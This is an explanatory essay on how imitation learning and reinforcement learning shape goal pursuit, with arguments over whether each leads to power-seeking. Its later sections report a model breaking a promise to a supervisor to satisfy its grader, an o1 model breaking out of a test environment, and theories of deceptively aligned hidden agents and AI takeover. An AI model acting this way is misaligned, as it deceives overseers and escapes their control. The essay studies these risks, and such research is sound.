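A robot that acts on an inferred goal may still fail the changed-payoff test. If the customer moves to another street, the reward AIRL learned is still for reaching the old door. Retraining on that reward would teach the robot to get there by any open route, until someone provided new demonstrations or changed the reward.

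Engineers use cloning, GAIL and AIRL to get a machine to do what a demonstrator did. That shared purpose doesn't determine whether the machine will pursue a goal. AIRL trains its learner to seek an inferred outcome, and Pirotta and colleagues' model chooses actions by their predicted return, so both build some goal pursuit into imitation by design.

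## Reinforcement learning on top of an imitation-trained model

Developers who can score outcomes automatically don't need to infer a reward from demonstrations. They often train a network to copy demonstrations first, then continue with reinforcement learning on the score. OpenAI did this to get VPT to make diamond pickaxes, and companies train language models to reason in much the same way. The copied policy, called an imitation prior, gives the network behaviors worth trying, and the reward changes how often the network uses each one.

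### What a KL penalty does

Reinforcement learning can quickly erase what a network learned by copying. To limit this, developers often subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities π have moved from the prior's probabilities π₀. For a single choice among actions a with average rewards r(a), training then maximizes:

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π₀(a)]

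The first sum is the average reward, the second is the KL divergence, and β sets the cost of moving away from the prior. The best policy is:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a) / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(r(a) / β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, solve the formula for r(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes:

β log Z − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π*(a)]

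The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is also a KL divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose a cloned delivery robot takes the canal path 1% of the time, and the engineers give a reward of 1 for that path and 0 for any other. With β = 1, the best policy takes the canal path with probability 0.01e / (0.01e + 0.99), or about 3%. With β = 0.2, e⁵ replaces e and the probability rises to 60%. With β = 0.1, it is over 99%. If the cloned robot had zero probability of taking the canal path, the probability would stay at zero for any β.

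Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that without a penalty, maximizing reward makes a language model collapse into a degenerate distribution, with all its probability on a few outputs.

Return conditioning also reweights recorded behavior, but it handles luck differently. In the gambling task, a decision transformer conditioned on a return of 1 took the gamble half as often as the safe action. The KL formula uses each action's average reward, which was −2.5 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action. With β = 1 and equal priors, the best policy takes the gamble e^(−3.5) times as often as the safe action, or about once for every 33 safe choices.

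The penalty can also prevent learning if the prior is overconfident. For two normal distributions over steering angles with the same variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². A difference of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 when the variance is 0.01 and 5 when it is 0.001. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment with a prior whose average actions reached 60% of the best possible performance. When the researchers reduced the prior's variance but kept its average actions the same, training became unstable and returns fell.

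### How VPT learned to make diamond pickaxes

Baker and colleagues gave VPT 10 minutes in a new Minecraft world to obtain a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. The agent received a reward for each item in the usual sequence, from logs to the pickaxe itself, with higher rewards for items near the end. A version of VPT with 248 million parameters trained for about 1.3 million episodes. The result depended heavily on the policy it started from:

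| Starting policy | Reward reached | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Cloned from the full set of videos | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Cloned further on early-game videos | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| The same, without the KL penalty | Stalled after 100,000 episodes | Crafting tables |

An agent with random weights rarely starts learning because collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. If it attacked with probability one half at each step, it would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries. The cloned policy could already chop down trees, so its attempts produced rewards, and training could reinforce the actions that led to them.

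The second agent never learned to smelt iron, probably because its prior smelted too rarely even when it had the materials. The KL formula describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. If the prior takes an action once in a million tries, the agent will need about a million tries to discover that the action is rewarded.

The KL penalty helped for a related reason. While the agent learns to collect logs, no reward depends on its ability to make a wooden pickaxe, so changes to the network can destroy that ability before it becomes useful. The penalty keeps the agent close to the imitation-trained model, which preserves the ability until the agent has the materials and helped it move further from its usual behavior later on.

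The best agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes and collected diamonds in almost 20%, while people given the same objective did so in 57% and 15%. People were still more likely to finish the diamond pickaxe, which they did in 12% of episodes. The agent also learned efficient mining patterns and returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier.

Copying therefore supplied the basic skills and made useful attempts likely, while reward made the agent combine those skills far more reliably. But the designers set the order of the steps by rewarding each item, so an agent could collect these rewards by learning what usually comes next, without planning for a diamond pickaxe. One test would be to give the agent a finished iron pickaxe at the start. An agent pursuing diamonds would skip the stone pickaxe, while one following a habit might still make it. Scores from ordinary new worlds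 don't show whether the agent is planning or following a habit.

### Copying and reward on the same tasks

Because VPT's second training stage built on its first, its results don't show how imitation and reward compare as training signals. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, trained two agents from scratch to navigate simulated buildings in Habitat, a robotics simulator. One learned to copy the shortest routes found by a planner. The other learned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with rewards for moving closer to the goal and for reaching it. Both used the same kind of network and trained on 2,000 pairs of starting points and goals in each of four buildings.

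On routes from the training set, the clone succeeded about 96% of the time. On new pairs in the same buildings, the PPO agent succeeded 96.75% of the time, and it outperformed the clone both there and in new buildings. When Song doubled the number of demonstrations, the clone nearly caught up on a measure that gives less credit for longer routes, but it still reached the goal less often. When the clone succeeded, it took the shortest route, while the PPO agent often took a longer one.

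Song suggests that reinforcement learning combines parts of earlier journeys, including failed ones, into new routes. A simpler explanation is that the PPO agent practiced in states it reached by mistake, while the clone saw only perfect routes. DAgger would give a clone practice in such states without any reward, so comparing it with PPO would help separate the effects of the reward and the data. The PPO agent also relied on guidance from the reward, and failed completely without the part for moving closer to the goal.

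Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, tested the combination on a generalist agent called GEA. Like Gato, it handles robot control, games and navigation with one network. They first cloned 2.2 million successful episodes and then used PPO in three of the environments, while continuing some of the cloning:

| Tasks | Cloning only | Cloning and reward |
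|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects in unseen houses | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Procgen video games, as a share of expert scores | 36.1% | 44.0% |
| Planning household rearrangement | 15.5% | 50.0% |
| All other tasks | 69.5% | 70.5% |

The gains were almost entirely in the environments where GEA had practiced with reward. This suggests it learned to do those tasks better but didn't learn a general ability to pursue whatever goal it received.

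In another experiment, Szot and colleagues used a smaller model that picked up objects 57% of the time after cloning. PPO raised this to 83%. Cloning 10,000 of the model's own successes made the model worse, and the team suspects that the data lacked variety. In theory, repeated retraining on successes can lead to an optimal policy, but the team did this only once.

Reward can also lead a robot to a method that no demonstrator used, as when the simulated ant with an inferred reward crawled on its hind legs. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) encourages variety in robot policies that started from demonstrations. The robot tries the same task several times, and training gives a bonus to successful attempts that differ from the others. An attempt that is unusual for the robot may still resemble a demonstration, so to show that reward produced a new strategy, researchers would also have to check that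 no demonstration used it.

### Does reward generalize better than copying?

For language models, the corresponding comparison is between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, or further training to copy recorded answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a card game in which a model combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. In a second task, the model navigated with compass directions in training and with commands such as "left" in the test.

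The team first fine-tuned a model, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computing. The figures below are success rates under the changed rules, except that the navigation figures count correct steps:

| Task | Starting model | More copying | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
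| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation task resembles a changed-dynamics test, but it is easier than driving with reversed steering because the model learns the new commands from text. Imitation training removed almost all of the model's ability to adapt.

Some of the advantage may have come from practice at correcting mistakes. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer and the model could try again. With ten checks per problem, performance under the changed card rules rose by 5.99 percentage points, but with one check it rose by only 0.48. The results also depended on how much fine-tuning came first. Without any, the model rambled so much that reinforcement learning failed on the card game. After too much, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the model's ability to follow new rules.

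Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributes much of the failure of copying to instructions that never changed during training. The robot policies similarly ignored their instructions because the scene already identified the task. When Lin varied the instructions and added worked reasoning to the answers, copying matched or beat reinforcement learning on a version of the card game and on Sokoban. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

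The amount of data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a model on mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Copying one correct answer per problem did less well, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When the model copied about 138,000 answers, matching the total number of attempts in reinforcement learning, it did about as well. About 98,000 of those answers were wrong, but they may still have contained useful steps.

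The best result came from training a model to copy a mixture of answers, 90% from the reward-trained model and 10% from a larger model. This did better than reinforcement learning, but most of the data depended on another model having already learned from reward. The result is strong evidence that a model can acquire the gains from reward training by copying, as in policy distillation, but weaker evidence that demonstrations could have replaced reward from the start.

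### Does reward only sharpen what the model could already do?

The KL formula can't give probability to an answer that the prior would never produce. Some researchers think reinforcement learning on language models mostly makes existing good answers more common. Yang Yue and colleagues, a different team from the developers of Pixels2Play, raised the question in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

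The argument depends on how many attempts a model gets. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called Pass@k, is:

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost always solve both, while the reinforcement-trained model would solve only the first.

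*MS-TTRL* (2026) reports that earlier studies found this pattern of higher Pass@1 and lower Pass@k at large k. Those studies suggest that training concentrates the model on fewer ways of reaching a correct answer. Researchers have responded with methods that reward success across several attempts or encourage more exploration, so the narrowing may be partly due to the training method.

Two other findings fit the idea of sharpening. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviors that models learned in pretraining. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* describes evidence that reinforcement learning leaves about 80% of a model's weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning leaves about 20% unchanged. A small change to the weights could still have a large effect on what a model can do.

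Part of the dispute is about what counts as an existing ability. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps and the original model gets each one right half of the time, so it completes the proof about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the proof 13% of the time. This is sharpening in one sense, because the original model could already produce each step, but in practice sampling from that model would never have yielded the whole proof.

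VPT is similar because its cloned policy never showed the whole sequence needed to smelt iron. Song's PPO agent learned to navigate with no demonstrations, so reinforcement learning in general can do more than sharpen a copied policy. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to language models at different points in pretraining to study how this depends on the starting model. It compares the results with those of copying correct solutions and of copying followed by reinforcement learning.

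Reinforcement learning could produce goal pursuit even if it only sharpens existing behavior. A model trained to imitate many demonstrators may have learned both habits and flexible strategies, and reward could make the flexible strategies dominant if they earn more reward. It could also make a habit dominant if the habit is enough to get the reward.

### What does a reward-trained policy seek?

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues describe an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the character runs through a level to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right end during training. When the team put it elsewhere, the agent usually still ran to the right end. It could still avoid obstacles but didn't seek the coin.

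When the coin is always at the right end of the level during training, a policy that runs right and a policy that seeks the coin can take the same actions and get the same return, so REINFORCE would strengthen both equally. The agent's mistake resembles causal confusion, but it is about what led to reward rather than what caused a demonstrator's action. The mistake also doesn't show whether the agent pursues the right end of the level or merely has a habit of running right. Blocking the usual route would help distinguish the two.

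In REINFORCE, the return determines how training changes the policy, but it isn't an input to the policy. A delivery robot can learn to hand over parcels without representing the company's points. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so one shouldn't assume that the trained agent wants reward.

Still, a model that knows about its training might learn to seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They define a reward-seeking model as one that represents the grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

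To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table gives the share that broke it:

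| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The leadership always had the opposite preference, so a model that followed it would have shown the reverse pattern. The late version followed the grader much more strongly. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations with less dramatic choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the models' behavior changed comparatively little during training.

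This experiment is close to a changed-payoff test, since the researchers changed what the model believed would earn reward and observed whether its behavior changed. However, they had to retrain the model to give it the new beliefs, which differs from telling a fixed policy that the payoff has changed. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to what its grader rewards, though the strength of the trend varied among the evaluations. They don't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

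Other models may not behave this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues found that training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flawed tests strengthened the effect, raising the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

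### Why some traits spread during training

Seeking reward could spread because it works in many situations. Suppose a model trains for 100 steps, split evenly across ten environments. Each environment has its own useful trick, but checking what the grader rewards works in all ten. Each trick then gets 10 steps of reinforcement, while checking the grader gets 100. If each step multiplies the odds of a behavior by 1.1, the odds of each trick increase by a factor of about 2.6 and the odds of checking the grader by a factor of about 13,800. The general strategy could therefore overtake the tricks even if it started out a thousand times rarer. With only one environment, both would get 100 steps and the trick would stay ahead.

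This arithmetic is too simple for a real network, where behaviors compete and their advantages shrink as they become common. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show that more varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on different training pipelines and models, and they argue that developers need to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits to address the root cause.

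More varied training can remove a mistaken aim, such as running right instead of toward the coin, because the coin won't always be on the right. But if the grader's judgment determines the reward everywhere, variety won't remove the strategy of working out what the grader will reward.

The starting policy also matters, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model tries. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect that could let a small early advantage grow. Developers might use this effect to spread traits they want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial behavior. The improvements extended to areas outside the training data and persisted when people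 tried to undermine them.

### When staying close to a predictor isn't enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty can fail to prevent a reward-trained agent from doing things its demonstrators would never do, because the penalty keeps the agent close to a prediction of what the demonstrators would do rather than to what they would actually do.

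Suppose no courier would ever drive down the canal path, but the cloned robot gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule it out. This prediction is nearly perfect, since the KL divergence of the couriers from the clone is only 0.01. A reward of 1 for taking the path, with β = 0.2, then raises the probability to 60%. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of about 2.1 from the clone but an infinite divergence from the couriers, who never take the path.

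Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor makes this problem hard to avoid. Their predictor considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For any explanation, there is another that agrees with it until some new event E and then switches to maximizing reward. If E has never happened, the recordings fit both equally well. The second program is longer by at most:

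Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the utility function, E is the new event, vξ combines the target value v with the predictor's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. The predictor must give the switched version at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, so once E happens, the agent can switch to maximizing reward with a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits.

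For example, if Δ were 20 for "it snows for the first time, so maximize reward from now on", the predictor would have to give that explanation about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. The 20 bits count only once, however long the agent continues. More recordings help very little, because simple events keep happening for the first time. The result holds however careful the demonstrators are.

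To look for a similar effect in practice, the team trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student, and the agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent also started from Mixtral and had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had gone silent, Mixtral predicted more silence too. When another model compared conversations, it rated the original Mixtral teacher above the agent with the larger KL budget 88.7% of the time.

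A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this, so the agent had probably moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral's. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple behavior that people rarely show while keeping a small KL divergence from its base model. It doesn't demonstrate the more dangerous behavior in the theorem, and Cohen and colleagues write that current systems are too weak to exhibit exactly that failure.

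They propose a more cautious predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns to it. Suppose three explanations assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0 to a left turn, and 0.3, 0.4 and 1 to a right turn. The cautious predictor assigns 0 to left, 0.3 to right, and the remaining 0.7 to asking a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent with a finite KL budget can never take an action that the demonstrators would never take.

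No one knows how to compute such a predictor for a large model. Using one would also restrict useful behavior. An agent confined to what its demonstrators might do would have to ask for help or hold back when the best action was one they would never have taken.

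## What the training route implies for arguments about power-seeking

Confining an agent to what its demonstrators might do rules out some useful behavior, but it might also keep the agent from seeking power. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, which researchers call instrumental convergence, assumes that training produces a system that pursues some outcome. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any outcome, so a capable enough system would try to get them even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. In the extreme case, it would take control away from people, since they could switch it off or use the resources for something else.

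Suppose a delivery robot aims to make as many deliveries as possible over the next ten years. It would benefit from having more vehicles and from stopping the company from scrapping it. If it aimed only to deliver the parcel on board, it would finish in six minutes, which is too short to build up a fleet and benefit from it. A robot that merely copies a courier's turns has no use for a fleet, because it doesn't choose its turns for their consequences.

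The argument for power-seeking depends on the premise that training produces systems that pursue outcomes. If imitation doesn't produce such systems, or produces only ones that pursue outcomes in the limited way people do, the argument is much weaker for imitation-trained agents.

### Why a good imitator might be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would be very unlikely to take over the world and let humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Because training pushes the imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to justify every step of the scenario.

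Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has given a simpler reason to think imitation is safer. He argues that an imitator won't deliberately do things its demonstrator wouldn't do, while a model trained on human ratings may find creative and harmful ways to get a high rating. This argument doesn't rule out accidents, such as the cloned robot that turns wide and ends up on the grass. If a clone ran a power station, its mistakes could do a lot of damage even if it wasn't seeking power.

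A formal result supports the same idea for an idealized learner. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask the demonstrator what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, the paper puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. The imitator's requests for help also quickly become rarer. An ordinary behavioral clone can't ask for help, so the guarantee doesn't cover Gato or VPT.

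### What people would do with total power

People may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, rather than because they didn't want to. Matthew Barnett raised this objection in reply to Grilo's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024), a forum post that introduced an early version of the paper of the same title. Nobody has ever had total power within reach, so there are no data on what people would do with it. Barnett agrees that imitators are probably safe, but only because copying people is unlikely to make them enormously powerful. Barnett adds that relying on an AI system's weakness is a poor long-term strategy.

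Grilo answered that extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty, and that people usually gain power gradually. A good imitator would share both traits. Barnett replied that people gain power gradually because they have no faster way, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted to acquire $10 trillion without the broad consent of others.

Even a small minority could matter if there were many imitators. Suppose 1% of people would seize total power given the chance, and 100 imitators each reproduce a different person picked at random. The chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An imitator that always gave the most common response would never try, just as the low-temperature chess networks avoided individual players' blunders. Geoffrey Miller, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that some people want humanity to die out. Cohen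 and Hutter's argument provides little reassurance about a model trained on such people's behavior.

The objection is strongest for situations that no recordings cover. A company could run a million fast copies of one imitator, and together they might have more power than any demonstrator had. That situation would be off-distribution for the network, so its loss on ordinary recordings wouldn't show whether the copies would use that power. Cohen and Hutter can still reply that humans don't know how to take over the world, so an accurate copy of a human wouldn't know either. But that reply is about ability, and it is close to Barnett's own reason for thinking imitators are safe.

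### Copying a planner imperfectly

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitation might produce a dangerous planner by mistake. The argument has three steps:

1. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions, and that favors simple explanations, should end up with a good approximation of their planning.
2. The approximation won't be exactly right.
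3. The model may therefore plan in a way that conflicts with human interests, and such a planner would probably want power as a means to its ends.

A person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, or stop valuing more of a good thing past some point. A model trained to imitate that person might learn to plan the same way but without those limits. The argument applies to copying anything that plans far ahead, not only humans. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is, because small errors in the copy may be fairly harmless and developers might be able to rule out models that plan.

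Cohen and Hutter reply that a good predictor has to account for all of its data, and people don't plan without limits. Even a person who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper behaves differently from a planner that would take over the world to make sure the paper succeeds. A preference for simplicity counts against a model concluding that people plan perfectly in a few situations and with ordinary human limits in the rest, because that explanation of the data is cumbersome. Developers also couldn't easily train a model only on perfectly planned actions, because people can't recognize which actions those are.

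Suppose a network is trained on recordings of couriers, and their behavior has two possible explanations. Either they plan for as many deliveries as possible, with no limit, or they plan only until the end of their shift. The second explanation needs an extra detail, so suppose the network initially assigns it a probability 1,000 times lower. The recordings show couriers walking past unattended vans. An unlimited planner would take such a van half of the time, and a courier who plans only until the end of the shift would almost never take one, so each van left alone roughly doubles the odds of the second explanation. After 10 vans the two explanations are about equally likely, and after 20 the second is about 1,000 times as likely as the first.

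This favors Cohen and Hutter as long as the two explanations predict different behavior in the recordings. But an unlimited planner that expected to be caught would also leave the vans alone. If it would act differently from a courier only when it could avoid being caught, and no recording shows such a case, the simpler explanation remains favored. Krueger's argument is therefore most plausible in the same unrecorded situations as Barnett's.

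Krueger has also questioned whether neural networks weigh explanations in this orderly way. A network might suddenly learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits and shortcuts of human planning. It could be dangerous in between, though this would matter mainly if it could act in the world before training ended.

The imperfect copies in existing experiments have mostly not erred in the way Krueger worries about. The clone of Leela's search played too cautiously, and cloned drivers repeated their last action. Some chess clones outplayed the people they copied, but by averaging out mistakes, which doesn't require planning further ahead. These experiments are some evidence against that worry, though the networks may have been too limited to learn the kind of planning that would make it serious.

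### An agent hidden inside the imitator

A different worry is that some part of an imitator could develop ends of its own, find that the best way to achieve them is to control people, and then do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate a person who reasons about means and ends must contain that ability somewhere.

According to Cohen and Hutter, this confuses making a plan with carrying it out. A planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do. It might work out which emails and payments would get a batch of computers manufactured. But the computers won't be made unless something sends those emails and payments, and predicting a person's behavior doesn't require the subroutine to send anything.

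The distinction is less reassuring when the network's predicted actions take effect, as they can in the many AI agents that send emails. But those actions follow the plan that the imitated person would carry out, with that person's skill and aims. The danger therefore depends on whom the model imitates, and a language model that can play many characters might play a malicious one. Cohen and Hutter consider a model continuing a story about an AI taking over the world. A human author wouldn't know how to take over the world, so an accurate continuation wouldn't contain a plan that works. This argument is convincing for world takeover but not for fraud or sabotage, which plenty of human authors understand.

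In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the possibility that a network might contain an agent that behaves well during training only so that training won't change its goal, and that plans to act differently once deployed. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 examples involved reinforcement learning. An imitation-trained version of this agent would have to believe that its outputs affect a world that continues after the next update to its weights, and predicting human actions doesn't require that belief.

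They also doubt that the hidden agent could protect itself. To do well in training, the network must contain a part that predicts what a person would do. Let p be that prediction, q whatever the hidden agent would prefer, and g a switch that the agent controls:

output = g × p + (1 − g) × q

During training the agent must keep g at 1, which a fixed number could do just as well. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to repurpose the agent's parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. They don't regard this as conclusive, since it depends on the network's design. The pressure to repurpose the parameters could also be weak. If g is already 1 on every example, replacing the agent with a fixed number doesn't lower the loss, so the change must have another cause, such as a preference for simpler networks or competition for the same parameters.

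### Whose goal a copy pursues

Even a harmless imitator might count as pursuing goals if its demonstrator does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that imitation can produce an agent that isn't goal-directed. In an online discussion, a critic objected that a copy of a goal-directed agent can handle new situations only by using the same kind of reasoning as the original. A copy that can't handle new situations would be more like a tool than an agent.

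Shah replied that a borrowed goal is different from an agent's own. Suppose an assistant helps someone pursue one project and switches whenever that person takes up another. The assistant is directed at whatever the person is trying to do rather than at the first project itself, so it would have less reason to protect that project from interference or gather resources for it.

Another participant asked whether "the agent" meant the trained network alone or the network together with continued training. A frozen copy of someone pursuing the first project would probably keep pursuing it after the person had moved on, as a cloned robot might keep driving to a customer's old door. Shah meant a system that keeps learning from the person. The same distinction applies to Kenton and colleagues' thermostat, which adapts to a new heater only if its designers are counted as part of the system.

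Shah's preferred imitator, faced with a resource it had never seen before, would be unsure what the person it was imitating would do, and would watch or ask before taking it. Shah conceded that imitation learning as people practiced it then would extrapolate somehow. The imitator might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it so that nobody could have it.

A person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own aims, but a more capable imitator of that person should only get better at imitating them. This is a good reason to think that scale alone won't turn an imitator into a power-seeker, as long as imitation remains the training objective.

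### Learning without new demonstrations

Imitation may not remain the objective for long. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), accepts that imitators of humans aren't ruthless by default but expects other systems to overtake them. Random actions would almost never build a successful company or a new science, and Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice for how an AI finds actions that would. It could imitate people who already know how, or it could be a consequentialist, which wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about.

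A consequentialist system will use whatever means work, so Byrnes expects it to lie and cheat when that helps, unless someone finds a way to prevent this. If told to make a person happy, it might drug them. According to Byrnes, today's language models are different because they got nearly all of their abilities from imitating human text. But he still expects ruthless systems by default, because either developers will make language models consequentialist to take them further, or the models will keep relying on imitation, never get far beyond what people know, and be surpassed by another kind of AI.

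Byrnes illustrates what imitation lacks by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented science and industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would have to store entire new fields of knowledge, more than they could use from their context windows, so their weights would have to change. They would then need a way to select which new ideas to keep. Keeping whatever seemed right would let errors build up, while keeping what worked would in effect train the models toward an objective, and the influence of human text would fade. If each century added as much training data as the original human text, that text would make up only 1% of the total after 99 centuries.

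One commenter objected that people invent new fields, so a model that can't is a bad imitator. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to work out a field that doesn't exist yet. Laskin and colleagues' transformer, which copied how other agents learn, is evidence against the strictest version of this claim, but the new tasks it learned were small and similar to the ones in its training data.

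Another commenter suggested repeating the training that gives a model its character, so that it never drops below some share of the data. People also interpret new experiences in light of values they already hold, which tends to reinforce those values. The commenter thought such measures would more likely than not keep AI systems well behaved. But a small fixed share of character training might not be enough if the rest of the training rewarded behavior that conflicted with the model's character.

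Several commenters pointed out that humans are consequentialist enough to build civilizations, yet mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this lack of ruthlessness to evolved social instincts, and says nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI. Humans are therefore good evidence that capable, non-ruthless minds are possible, but weak evidence that ordinary reward training will produce them.

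Reward training can also produce agents that act from habit rather than by weighing consequences, as it did with some of the rats. That possibility is less reassuring in Byrnes's sealed world, because an agent won't invent a new science by repeating what earned reward in the past.

Byrnes also describes results that would be hard to reconcile with this view. The clearest would be for a company to train a capable model on reward alone, starting from random weights, and find that it wasn't ruthless. Spending more computing power on reinforcement learning than on imitation wouldn't be enough, since imitation might still supply most of the model's abilities. Similarly, discoveries by current language models can't settle what pure imitation can do, because developers have also trained those models on reward.

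### Why developers add reward

Developers add reward mainly because it makes systems more capable. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only provide information, partly because they are faster. If a person's checks take up half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. Users also want results rather than advice, so companies have an incentive to remove the person.

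The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. A system that acts can discover its own weaknesses and collect the data it needs, including data on the bad mistakes that recordings of experts leave out. Branwen's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict human moves, which brought it to the level of a professional player. Playing against itself, with reward for winning, then made it better than any human.

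Branwen's distinction between tools and agents differs from the one between imitation and reward. VPT acted in Minecraft before it received any reward, and a reward-trained model might only answer questions. The AlphaGo example is directly about training, however, and the later results for VPT and GEA fit the same pattern. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the incident isn't evidence that imitation alone has this effect.

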